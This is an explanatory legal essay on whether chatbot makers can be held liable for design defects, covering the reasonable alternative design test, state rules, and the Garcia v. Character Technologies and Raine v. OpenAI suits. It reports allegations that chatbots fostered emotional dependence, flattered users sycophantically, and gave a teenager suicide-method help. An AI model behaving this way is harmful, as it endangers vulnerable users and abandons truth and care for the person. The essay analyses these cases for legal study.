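# Chatbot Safeguards and the Reasonable Alternative Design Test in Product Liability

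## How the law decides that a design is defective

Product liability is the branch of law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries their products cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges developed case by case and some legislatures have since rewritten in part. Since 2024, chatbot makers have faced these claims from people who say long conversations with chatbots harmed them, and from families of people who died after such conversations.

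Many of the suits allege a design defect, which is a danger that comes from the design of a whole product line rather than a fault in one unit. In some states, that claim succeeds only if the plaintiff (the person who sues) can point to a reasonable alternative design. This is a safer design, feasible at the time, that would have reduced the harm without making the product unacceptably more expensive or less useful. Other states do not require one, though lawyers on both sides usually argue about it anyway. For a chatbot, the alternative will normally be a safeguard, meaning any feature of the model or the app that serves to prevent or limit harm to users or others. A court then has to decide what the company could have built, by what date, and what difference it would have made.

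### A saw without a guard

Suppose a company sells a power saw with a bare blade. A guard would add $10 to the cost of each saw and prevent one injury for every 100,000 saws sold. Each injury costs $2 million in medical care, lost earnings and suffering, or $20 for each saw sold. The company has therefore left in place a danger that it could have removed for half of what the injuries cost.

The result depends on the guard's benefits and drawbacks. A guard that prevented one injury per 400,000 saws would save only $5 per saw, and the saw without a guard would pass the test. A guard that stopped carpenters from making a common cut would also make the saw less useful, a loss with no set dollar value. If sawdust collected on the guard and hid the blade, the guard would cause some injuries, which would have to be subtracted from the saving.

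Juries rarely see such clear figures, but the reasoning is standard. In Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co. (1970), a case about an earth-moving machine without rear-view mirrors, the California Supreme Court described reasonable care in design as weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of the precaution. Two years later, in a case similar to the saw example, the same court held that a jury could find a power lawn mower defective because of an unguarded hole, even though any buyer could see it.

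The case is easier when one soda bottle in ten thousand explodes because of a hairline crack, since that bottle does not match the maker's own plans. Lawyers call this a manufacturing defect. The saw matches its plans and every other saw from the same factory, so the jury needs something else to compare it with. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how American courts dealt with this problem. In the mid-twentieth century, they developed strict liability largly with exploding bottles in mind. It makes the maker liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. As more plaintiffs challenged the designs themselves, judges turned towards a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives.

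### Section 2(b) and the proof it requires

The most demanding version of that test appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. The institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, so its Restatements are not law, but courts often follow them. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe".

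Feasibility alone does not satisfy that wording. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury charge, even if the technology of the day permitted a safer design, jurors must still decide whether the alternative was reasonable and whether its absence left the product not reasonably safe. For example, a sensor that stops a saw blade when it touches skin might be feasible but cost more than a reasonable maker would spend on a cheap saw.

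According to the section's official comments, as summarised in FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the alternative design must be practical and technologically feasible, but the plaintiff need not bring a prototype to court. Jurors compare the two designs from the viewpoint of a reasonable person and consider overall safety, not only safety in the plaintiff's own accident. Because no prototype is required, a bereaved family suing over a chatbot would not have to train a rival model. It might be enough for an expert to explain how the safeguard would have worked and what evidence supports that conclusion. The comments also help the defence, because a safeguard that would have protected one user while endangering many others would not count as safer.

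Jurors may weigh many factors. The comments list the size and probability of the foreseeable risks, the product's warnings and instructions, and the strength of consumers' expectations, including those created by the maker's marketing. Expectations created by marketing could matter a good deal for a company that advertises its chatbot as a friend.

A plaintiff can avoid the requirement to show a reasonable alternative design in two ways. The first is to show that the design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning the product is so dangerous and has so little use that no reasonable person who knew the facts would choose it. A general-purpose chatbot, which people use for homework and tax questions, seems unlikely to qualify, though a narrower companion app might be at greater risk. The second is to show that the design violates a product safety statute or regulation, so plaintiffs might also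 be able to use new state chatbot laws in private lawsuits.

Lawyers have argued for decades over how many states follow section 2(b). In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, the two professors who drafted the Restatement, call the requirement the majority position in American case law. John Vargo's 1996 survey, which their critics cite most, found only three states that required an alternative design under judge-made law and five that did so by statute. Sharkey takes a middle position, that few courts have adopted the strict requirement but most apply some form of risk-utility test. The dispute matters less to a plaintiff preparing a case than its length suggests, because a jury can hardly weigh the risks of a design without some idea of what else the maker could have done.

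### What ordinary users expect

Under the older consumer-expectations test, which comes from the institute's previous Restatement (1965), a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This test does not require an engineering analysis.

The consumer expectations test works well in simple cases. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, Baxter (1994) recalled a passenger who fell from her seat when a city bus turned sharply and she had no grab bar within reach. Her own account and photographs of the interior were enough to take the case to a jury, since jurors know what riding a bus is like and no expert could tell them what to expect of one.

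The saw exposes a weakness. Everybody can see that the blade is bare, so an ordinary buyer expects it to be dangerous, and on a strict reading the maker escapes. Cigarette companies have at times asked for this test for much the same reason. Another difficulty is that users of complicated products often have no settled expectations at all. The plaintiff in Soule broke both ankles when her Camaro collided with another car, and she blamed the way its wheel bracket and frame behaved under the impact. Baxter concluded that everyday experience could not tell a driver how those parts should perform in such a crash. The jury should have weighed risks and benefits instead. (She kept her $1.65 million award, because the lawyers had in fact tried the case that way.)

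A plaintiff who relies on consumer expectations alone takes a large risk, as the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) illustrates. Mallory Harcourt had owned a Tesla Model X for four days when her two-year-old son climbed in, with the key fob still inside, and put the car into gear. It pinned her against a wall. Before trial she dropped any risk-benefit argument and argued only that people expect a toddler to be unable to drive off in a car. The court agreed that people may well expect that but ruled against her. It reasoned that nearly every injury is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product would be defective. The car had a setting that required a four-digit code before driving, but Harcourt had never heard of it and said she would have used it. In a risk-benefit case, she could have asked the jury to decide whether Tesla should have made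 that setting more prominent or turned it on by default.

Chatbots probably fall on both sides of this line. A jury could find, without much help from experts, that ordinary people expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide. It is much less clear that people share any expectation about how a model will behave after several thousand messages, or about what it should remember from a month earlier. A careful lawyer would therefore plead both tests.

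### Strict liability and negligence

Most plaintiffs also claim negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The jury judges the product in a strict liability case, but in a negligence case it judges the company's conduct, including what its engineers knew, which warnings they ignored, and whether managers cut testing short to meet a launch date. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, the leading California opinion, Tobriner (1978) explained that a maker who took every reasonable precaution may therefore defeat a negligence claim and still be strictly liable, if the jury concludes with hindsight that the design was unsafe.

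Section 2(b) blurs that distinction, since "foreseeable" and "reasonable" are words from the law of negligence. Writing for the Florida Supreme Court in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, Pariente (2015) objected that the section makes strict liability harder to prove than negligence, because a plaintiff must prove everything negligence requires and also that an alternative design existed, even though courts created strict liability to make the plaintiff's task easier. That seems a fair criticism of the requirement as an absolute rule, but it has less force against weighing alternatives at all. Even Tobriner, who opposed heavy burdens on plaintiffs, thought that jurors in many design cases cannot avoid balancing competing considerations.

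Another advantage of negligence for people suing over software is that it remains available if a court decides that an app is not a product. California courts have split on that question, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Under either theory, the plaintiff must also prove causation, the link between the defect and the injury.

### Texas, California and Florida

Section 82.005 of the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. The alternative must be one that would in reasonable probability have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, using existing or reasonably achievable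 scientific knowledge. A plaintiff cannot avoid these requirements by suing in negligence, because the chapter's definition of a products liability action includes negligence claims.

The phrase about leaving the maker's control fits a shipped product, such as a saw, better than a chatbot. The company runs the chatbot on its own computers and may change it every few weeks, so one could argue that the relevant date is the day of each conversation. A later date would help the plaintiff because more safeguards would have existed by then.

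California law is more favourable to injured plaintiffs. In 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to tip. His co-workers shouted to him to jump, and when he did, falling lumber struck him. His experts said the machine should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar, seat belts, an automatic lock on its levelling lever and a "park" position. The jury found for the makers, but the California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly. Under Tobriner's opinion, a plaintiff can win on either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test (California's name for risk-utility). On the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff has to show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may consider the gravity and likelihood of the danger,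 the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and the drawbacks of that design for the product and its users. The court moved the burden because the evidence on these matters is technical and mostly held by the maker. That is at least as true of an AI company, which holds the training records, test results and conversation logs.

The shift has limits. Horvitz & Levy, a California law firm, points out that the 1978 decision arguably left open what the plaintiff must produce when there may have been no better design. Since Soule, a plaintiff challenging a complicated design will usually have to use the risk-benefit branch.

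Florida's rule comes from an asbestos case. William Aubin, a construction supervisor, breathed in dust from building materials in the early 1970s and developed a fatal cancer decades later. He won a judgment of about $6.6 million against Union Carbide, which had supplied the asbestos. An appeals court reversed the judgment, noting among other things that he had offered no alternative design. The Florida Supreme Court reinstated it. Pariente wrote that Florida plaintiffs may offer evidence of a safer design but are not required to, and that manufacturers may argue that none existed. Quoting the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, she warned that requiring an alternative design could exempt novel products from liability because nobody had yet designed a better one.

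In Florida as well, chatbot makers could reply that a language model is too complex to be judged by ordinary expectations. Faegre Drinker (2020), a law firm, reported an appeal over a medical device in which the trial judge had instructed the jury on the risk-utility test alone. The appeal court allowed that instruction, treating the device as too complex for ordinary expectations.

| State | Must the plaintiff prove a safer alternative? | How the case turns |
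|---|---|---|
| Texas (Texas Legislature, section 82.005) | Yes | The alternative must have been feasible at the time and must leave the product about as useful |
| California (Tobriner in Barker, Baxter in Soule) | No, though feasibility is a factor | Once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the maker must justify the design |
| Florida (Pariente in Aubin) | No, but either side may offer evidence | Consumer expectations come first, with room for risk-utility alone where the product is complex |

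### The layers of a chatbot

Safeguards can be added to a chatbot at several points, unlike a saw, which has one obvious place for a guard. The options differ in cost, speed, and how easily a plaintiff could show that a change would have worked.

The deepest layer is the model itself, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It first learns from an enormous quantity of writing, and post-training then shapes how it answers and what it refuses. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good replies, score the replies it gives, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This affects every conversation, including ones that nobody foresaw. It is also slow and somewhat unpredictable. A model that learns to refuse one dangerous kind of request may start refusing harmless ones that resemble it. A plaintiff who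 challenges this layer cannot point to a missing part, and has to argue from a pattern of behaviour that different training would have changed it.

Written instructions are far simpler. Before each conversation, the company gives the model a page or more of text that the user normally does not see, which might include an instruction to offer a helpline number whenever someone mentions suicide. An engineer can change this text in minutes, so feasibility is rarely in doubt. The effect is less certain, because the instructions are one of many influences on the model and a long conversation keeps adding others.

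A classifier is a separate program that scores messages or conversations for signs of a risk such as self-harm. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold the company chooses. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve a person in real danger, a classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real. False alarms do almost no harm if they only bring up a helpline number, but they do a great deal if they send police to someone's door.

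A chatbot's memory consists of the text of the current conversation and, in some apps, notes from earlier ones. A company can shorten this memory, erase it, or use it for safety, for instance by carrying a warning sign from one conversation into a later one. Each message may look harmless without the earlier ones. But memory can also carry a dark theme from one day to the next, and it leaves the company holding very private information.

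The app surrounding these layers is ordinary software. It can show a break reminder, lock the chat after a set time, close a conversation or notify a parent, regardless of what the model writes. It is the layer most like a blade guard, and likely the easiest to explain to a jury. The outermost layer is the rules on who may use the service, such as a minimum age, age checks and account suspensions. These rules can remove a risk entirely for the people they exclude, but those people also lose all the benefits of the product.

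The layers may belong to different companies. A small firm may rent a model from a large developer and control only the instructions and the app. Sharkey argues that the developer could still be liable as the supplier of a defective component. Even so, if a plaintiff proposes different post-training, only the developer could have made that change.

### Four questions for any safeguard

Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by defence lawyers, lists injury, causation and feasible alternative design as the traditional principles that still limit claims over chatbots. Together with the state rules above, these principles suggest four questions to ask about each safeguard.

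A competitor's product is often the best evidence that a safer design was feasible at the time. In the loader case, the defence expert testified that no rival machine of similar lifting height came with stabilising arms, then conceded that one competitor offered them as an option on a taller model. A safeguard that the defendant released after the injury can also be useful evidence, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars its use to prove a defect. A judge may still admit it if the company disputes that the change was feasible. The date also matters, because a safeguard that took a year of research to build may not have been available when the user needed it.

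Courts also ask whether the alternative design would have reduced the plaintiff's harm. General Motors argued in Soule that the collision would have broken the driver's ankles however the car was designed. The court accepted the principle that a defect is not the legal cause of an injury if the same injury would have happened anyway. A chatbot company can similarly argue that a user had already seen a helpline number and ignored it, or would have moved to another service. Even in Texas, the plaintiff needs to show only a reasonable probability that the alternative design would have significantly reduced the risk.

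Every safeguard will sometimes make a chatbot less useful to people such as novelists writing about suicide, nurses asking about dangerous doses, and mourners who want to talk about death late at night. The question is how often and how badly it will get in their way. The Texas statute allows some loss of usefulness, ruling out only an alternative that would substantially impair the product's utility.

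Courts also consider whether the alternative design would create new dangers. The loader's makers said that seat belts would have trapped an operator who needed to get out quickly. In another California case, about a worker who caught his leg in a cotton picker, defence experts suggested that an emergency switch within reach might give a false sense of security and make the machine more dangerous. The trial court still found the design defective. The problem is more acute for chatbots, because a safeguard that ends a conversation to protect someone in crisis may also leave that person on their own.

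## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether a chatbot is a product

A chatbot maker can avoid most arguments about safer designs if it persuades a judge that it never sold a product. Product liability law developed around things such as saws and cars, and a company that answers messages over the internet can plausibly say it provides a service. If a court agrees, the plaintiff can't use strict liability and has to rely on negligence or consumer protection law. The best-known ruling on this question is from a Florida suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy.

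According to his mother's complaint, Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Over the next months he spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with a character he had said he loved, and died by suicide.

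His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The defendants included Character Technologies, which runs the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men that August as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Tech Policy Press's case tracker, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, lists strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices among her claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), decided on 21 May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the claims go ahead. The case was at the pleading stage, when a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they state a valid claim. That July the court refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) note in *AI-Based Technologies and Products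 Liability Law*.

No jury heard the case. Garcia agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other suits. The filings describe a settlement in principle and contain no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), and the parties have not disclosed the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the suit and gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. So the court never found that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is trying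 to sell its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

### Defects in the app and ideas within it

A Florida plaintiff who claims strict liability must prove that a product was defective. The 1965 Restatement, which Florida follows, does not define "product" but gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 Restatement covers tangible goods, as well as electricity and other things when people buy and use them much as they do tangible goods. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

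Conway did not decide whether software in general is a product. She began with the rule that courts do not usually treat ideas, images or words as products. One mother lost a suit against a video game maker after a player stabbed her son, because the harm came from the game's ideas. But judges distinguish ideas from whatever delivers them. In an earlier Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than any idea it expressed.

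Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of grievance. Conway named four that concerned design:

- the app did not confirm users' ages
- it had no mechanism for reporting problems
- the company had programmed its characters to use human mannerisms
- users could not exclude indecent content

The complaints about the sexual nature of the conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide concerned content, but the conversations remained part of the case. Conway reasoned that even if they ultimately harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Character.AI was therefore a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

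Garcia would have had to prove that causal step at trial, and it is weaker for some of the four defects than for others. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, and Sewell was 14, so an age check alone would have let him in. It could have helped only if the company had combined it with another measure, such as a ban on minors or a restricted version for them.

The order also leaves out most of what the first part of a design defect trial would cover. Conway did not decide whether the design was defective or whether a safer one was feasible. She did not apply the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test, or ask Garcia for an alternative design, which Florida does not require. Her ruling does not bind other judges, even in Florida, and some of the decisions it relies on carry little weight. One of the closest she cited, about the missing age checks on the dating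 app Grindr, was only a recommendation, and the parties ended that case before the court adopted it.

### The mushroom encyclopedia

The usual authority for the rule that ideas are not products is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, a 1991 decision by a federal appeals court in California, though Conway cited other cases for it. Two people relied on an encyclopedia to tell them which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The court reasoned that strict liability suits physical objects, and that publishers who had to pay for every dangerous mistake in a book would become afraid to publish. It also rejected their negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check an author's facts.

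That seems a serious problem for anyone suing over what a chatbot wrote, but the Winter court allowed exceptions. It accepted other judges' treatment of aeronautical charts as products because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A plaintiff who had asked a chatbot for a safe dose of a medicine could compare the chatbot to a chart, but the comparison is less convincing for a boy talking to a chatbot playing a fictional queen.

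A plaintiff can also reply that a chatbot company differs from a publisher. Putnam printed what an author had written, whereas a chatbot company builds the system that produces the text, can test it on thousands of conversations before release, and can change it afterwards. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, contrast traditional software, which does what its programmers specified, with generative AI, which works by probability. Because each reply is new, nobody at the company chose the sentence a user read, which makes it harder to describe that sentence as the company's idea. The defence can use the same fact to argue that a sentence nobody planned is hardly a design choice either.

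### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution gives users a right to receive what the characters write. This argument would defeat negligence claims as well. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, and since New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) the Supreme Court has applied it to damages that courts award in private lawsuits.

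Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. The company still had to show that the characters' output was speech, and it pointed out that video games and social media posts receive protection. Conway answered that games are protected because they communicate ideas, through devices such as plot and dialogue, and that the defendants had not explained why words a model strings together are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they were.

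For support, Conway cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett suggested that if a company's staff write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their own expressive choice. The answer might be different if an algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like, or if a company leaves an AI tool to decide what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the AI tool. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, says outright that the outputs lack the human intention that expression requires.

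Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thinks this part of the ruling is plainly wrong. In a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that stringing words together is what speech means, and that the only real question is who is speaking. He adds that Barrett's opinion was a concurrence and therefore not law. He also thinks the defendants may have weakened their case by relying on users' right to receive the text instead of their own right to publish it. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, agrees that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. On that view, most injury claims would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

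Goldman and Calvert seem to have the stronger argument about the words themselves. If chatbot output were never speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor and no user could object. But treating the output as speech does not defeat every claim about a chatbot. A bookshop still needs fire exits, even though its books are protected speech. The dispute then depends on Conway's line, and on whether a given safeguard is more like a fire exit or a change to the books.

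### Where the line blurs

An age check is clearly a design choice, because it happens before anyone writes anything and works the same way whatever people discuss, while a character's remark about suicide in a particular conversation is clearly content. The human mannerisms on Conway's list are harder to classify. In the complaint, Garcia objected that an ellipsis appears beside a character's name, as if somebody were typing, and that characters write hesitations such as "Uhm". The ellipsis is part of the app's display. The "Uhm" is text, like everything else the character writes, yet Conway grouped it with the design choices. Her idea of design therefore covers some of what a model writes, at least when the company is alleged to have built the habit in.

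Conway also held that Google could be liable as the supplier of a defective component. The alleged defect was the human-like nature of the language model inside the app. She wrote that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public, but Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and provided computing services suited to the company's specific needs. That makes the order narrower than the rule Goldman worries about, under which any company that supplies a model could be strictly liable for whatever another firm builds with it.

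The hardest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or safety. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs complain of the chatbot's "sycophantic design".

There is a good case for treating sycophancy as design. It can come from post-training, when the people who score the model's replies prefer flattering ones and the model learns to flatter users about their poems and business plans alike. The company can measure and reduce this tendency, and the tendency doesn't express any particular idea. Barrett's distinction also supports treating it as design, since a sycophantic model is a lot like an algorithm that gives each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

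The defence would answer that the only way to make a model less agreeable is to change what it says. A company might describe a warm and encouraging tone as an editorial choice, like an advice columnist's, and argue that holding it liable for agreeing with people punishes agreement. This argument becomes stronger the more deliberately the company chose the model's character. Oddly, a developer that had written careful principles for its model would then have a better free speech defence than one that had let flattery develop from users' ratings.

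Much probably depends on how a plaintiff describes the problem. It sounds like a design defect if the plaintiff describes a general tendency that the developer could have reduced across all subjects, but like a complaint about ideas if the plaintiff lists beliefs that the model should not have endorsed.

Characters that users create raise another difficulty, because the name and description a user supplies look like the user's own expression. A company might invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But Garcia's complaint alleged that custom characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

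Goldman argues that examples like these show the line is "illusory", because nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. He also argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nothing intangible should ever count as a product. The first objection is weaker than he suggests. A plaintiff may well need to quote conversations to show that a model flatters its users, but they can use the words as evidence of a defect without claiming that the words are the defect. His point about expression is harder to answer, especially for post-training.

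Goldman also argues that the Constitution bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app without one cannot be defective. His argument is weaker now than when he wrote, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The decision does not cover ordinary chatbots, but it means an age requirement can be constitutional when minors might otherwise reach sexual material, which is part of what Garcia alleged.

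John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor whom JURIST quotes, objects more broadly that courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences of strict liability for AI, and that it would discourage systems whose benefits are mostly invisible. This is a fair objection to liability that ignores alternative designs. It has less force under a risk-utility test, where the maker can present evidence of those benefits.

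### The question returns in 2026

Before Garcia, courts had disagreed about whether product liability law applied to online platforms. In 2023 a federal judge in California compared some functions of social media platforms to tangible goods and let product claims proceed. That October a state judge in California held that the platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the Garcia ruling as extending the federal judge's approach from social media to chatbots. SCOCAblog argues that California courts should do the same because they modernised consumer protection for new technology a century ago.

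McWaters and Stubblefield, who are defence lawyers, treat the California court's name for the coordinated suits, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", as a further sign of acceptance that chatbots are products. That seems to read too much into the name, because coordination puts similar cases before one judge without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, which is much closer to the mushroom encyclopedia case than to anything in *Garcia*. One widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech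 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge does not have to follow Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia*.

Defamation is another way to sue over a chatbot's words. In July, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in which the activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's chatbot falsely linked him to sexual assault. Judge Meghan Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", Claims Journal (2026) reports. Defamation concerns the words themselves, so Starbuck does not have to separate the app from its ideas. The ruling is of limited use to bereaved families, who usually complain that a chatbot encouraged or failed to protect someone, not that it damaged a reputation.

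### Which alternatives a plaintiff can propose

If other courts adopt Conway's distinction, it will affect which alternative designs plaintiffs propose as well as whether they can sue. The safest proposals are those a lawyer can describe without saying what the model should have written, such as an age check, a message to a parent, a setting that blocks sexual content, or a session limit (a cap on chat time or a forced break). A proposal that a character should have answered a particular message differently comes close to asking the jury to edit a conversation.

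A classifier that looks for signs of self-harm falls somewhere in between. It has to read what people write, and a company could object that it singles out one subject. But the app itself takes the next step, such as showing a helpline number or ending the chat. A plaintiff can argue that the defect was the app's failure to act on a warning sign, regardless of what the character was saying. For changes to post-training, the better evidence would be a pattern across many test conversations, with figures showing how much different training reduces it.

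The proposed changes that are most clearly design rather than expression may be the hardest to connect to a death. A reporting button would have helped Sewell only if someone had pressed it, and according to the complaint, his parents did not know what the app was. The characters' human-like manner has a much closer connection, since he believed, according to the complaint, that the character he loved was real, but it is also the item on Conway's list closest to expression. A careful plaintiff would therefore combine several changes, such as an age check and a version for minors that limits their hours and removes the characters' human-like manner. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025, which is some evidence that an age-based rule was feasible by then.

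A plaintiff who had to fall back on negligence could use the same list of missing safeguards as evidence of carelessness. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it. In Texas, proving that a chatbot is not a product might even hurt its maker. The state's requirement of a safer alternative design applies to claims about defective products, so the company might lose that protection and face an ordinary negligence case.

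## Raine v. OpenAI and ending the conversation automatically

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), they named a safer design, alleging that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm automatically. They say OpenAI already had the means to do this, because ChatGPT blocked requests for copyrighted material. Megan Garcia did not have to name a safer design under Florida law, and she settled before anyone had to argue about one.

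No court has tested the family's account. According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he mentioned suicide. From January 2025 the chatbot answered his questions about methods. It later offered to help him write a note to his parents. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, the chatbot urged him not to leave one. He died on 11 April, hours after their last exchange. The suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

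### The design claim

The Raines challenge the design under both of California's tests. They argue that an ordinary person would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him instructions for suicide, and that the risks outweigh the benefits because safer designs were "already built into OpenAI's systems in other contexts". The complaint alleges three defects: conflicting instructions that kept the model from recognising suicide planning, features that encouraged emotional dependence, and the failure to end conversations automatically. The negligence claim similarly alleges that a careful company would have included "hard stops" for these conversations. The *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint* keeps both the strict liability and negligence design claims.

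California does not require the family to prove that an automatic ending was a safer alternative, but they would still be wise to define the term precisely, because it could describe several different products. These could differ in which signal triggers the ending, how strong the signal must be, what the user sees next, and how long the block lasts. The length of the block matters because closing one chat achieves little if the user can immediately open another.

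The Raines say in their complaint that a reasonable system would have suggested that Adam seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. They also object that nothing in the product notified his parents or sent him to a person. So they seem to be proposing a system that ends the conversation and also makes a crisis handoff, meaning that it passes a user at risk to a person such as a helpline worker, a parent or the emergency services. This design is easier to defend as safe than one that only ends the conversation, but the family would have to show that both parts were feasible.

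### What the flagged messages show

OpenAI runs classifiers over messages and images to estimate how likely they are to involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* alleges that this system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16 and had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

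If those figures are right, OpenAI can hardly say that nobody knew how to detect the danger, because its own software was already doing so. Detection is usually the difficult part of ending a conversation automatically. The remaining step, locking a chat when a score passes a threshold, is ordinary programming. The figures also help the negligence claim, because they suggest that the company had warnings and did not act on them.

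That last point depends on when the scores were produced. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems generated them as Adam wrote. But OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so anyone can score a set of messages later. If someone scored the chats only after his death, the results would show that the technology could recognise the messages, but not that OpenAI had received 377 warnings.

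The scores are less helpful in choosing a threshold. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50 percent or less. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a rule that closed the chat at 50 percent would be wrong for up to half of the messages near that line. A 90 percent rule would close fewer chats by mistake, and 23 of Adam's messages would still have triggered it. How much it could have helped depends on when the first of those messages came. Ending the chat in December could have changed four months of conversation, but by April only days were left.

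A rule based on the pattern of flags might work better than one based on a single message. According to the complaint, Adam and the chatbot were exchanging over 650 messages a day at their peak. At that rate, 20 flags a week would be fewer than one message in 200, so a tenfold rise over a few months would be easier to notice than any single flag. The Raines say OpenAI could analyse whole conversations in this way. That is a different capability from scoring single messages, so they will need better evidence for it than the message scores.

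The complaint also cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the tool detects self-harm with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. High accuracy doesn't show that the tool catches most self-harm messages if such messages are rare. If one message in a thousand concerned self-harm, a tool that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Small error rates also affect many people on a large service. Lawyers in the related suits cite OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If each of them sent one message and the tool wrongly flagged 0.2 percent, 1.4 million people would have their conversations ended.

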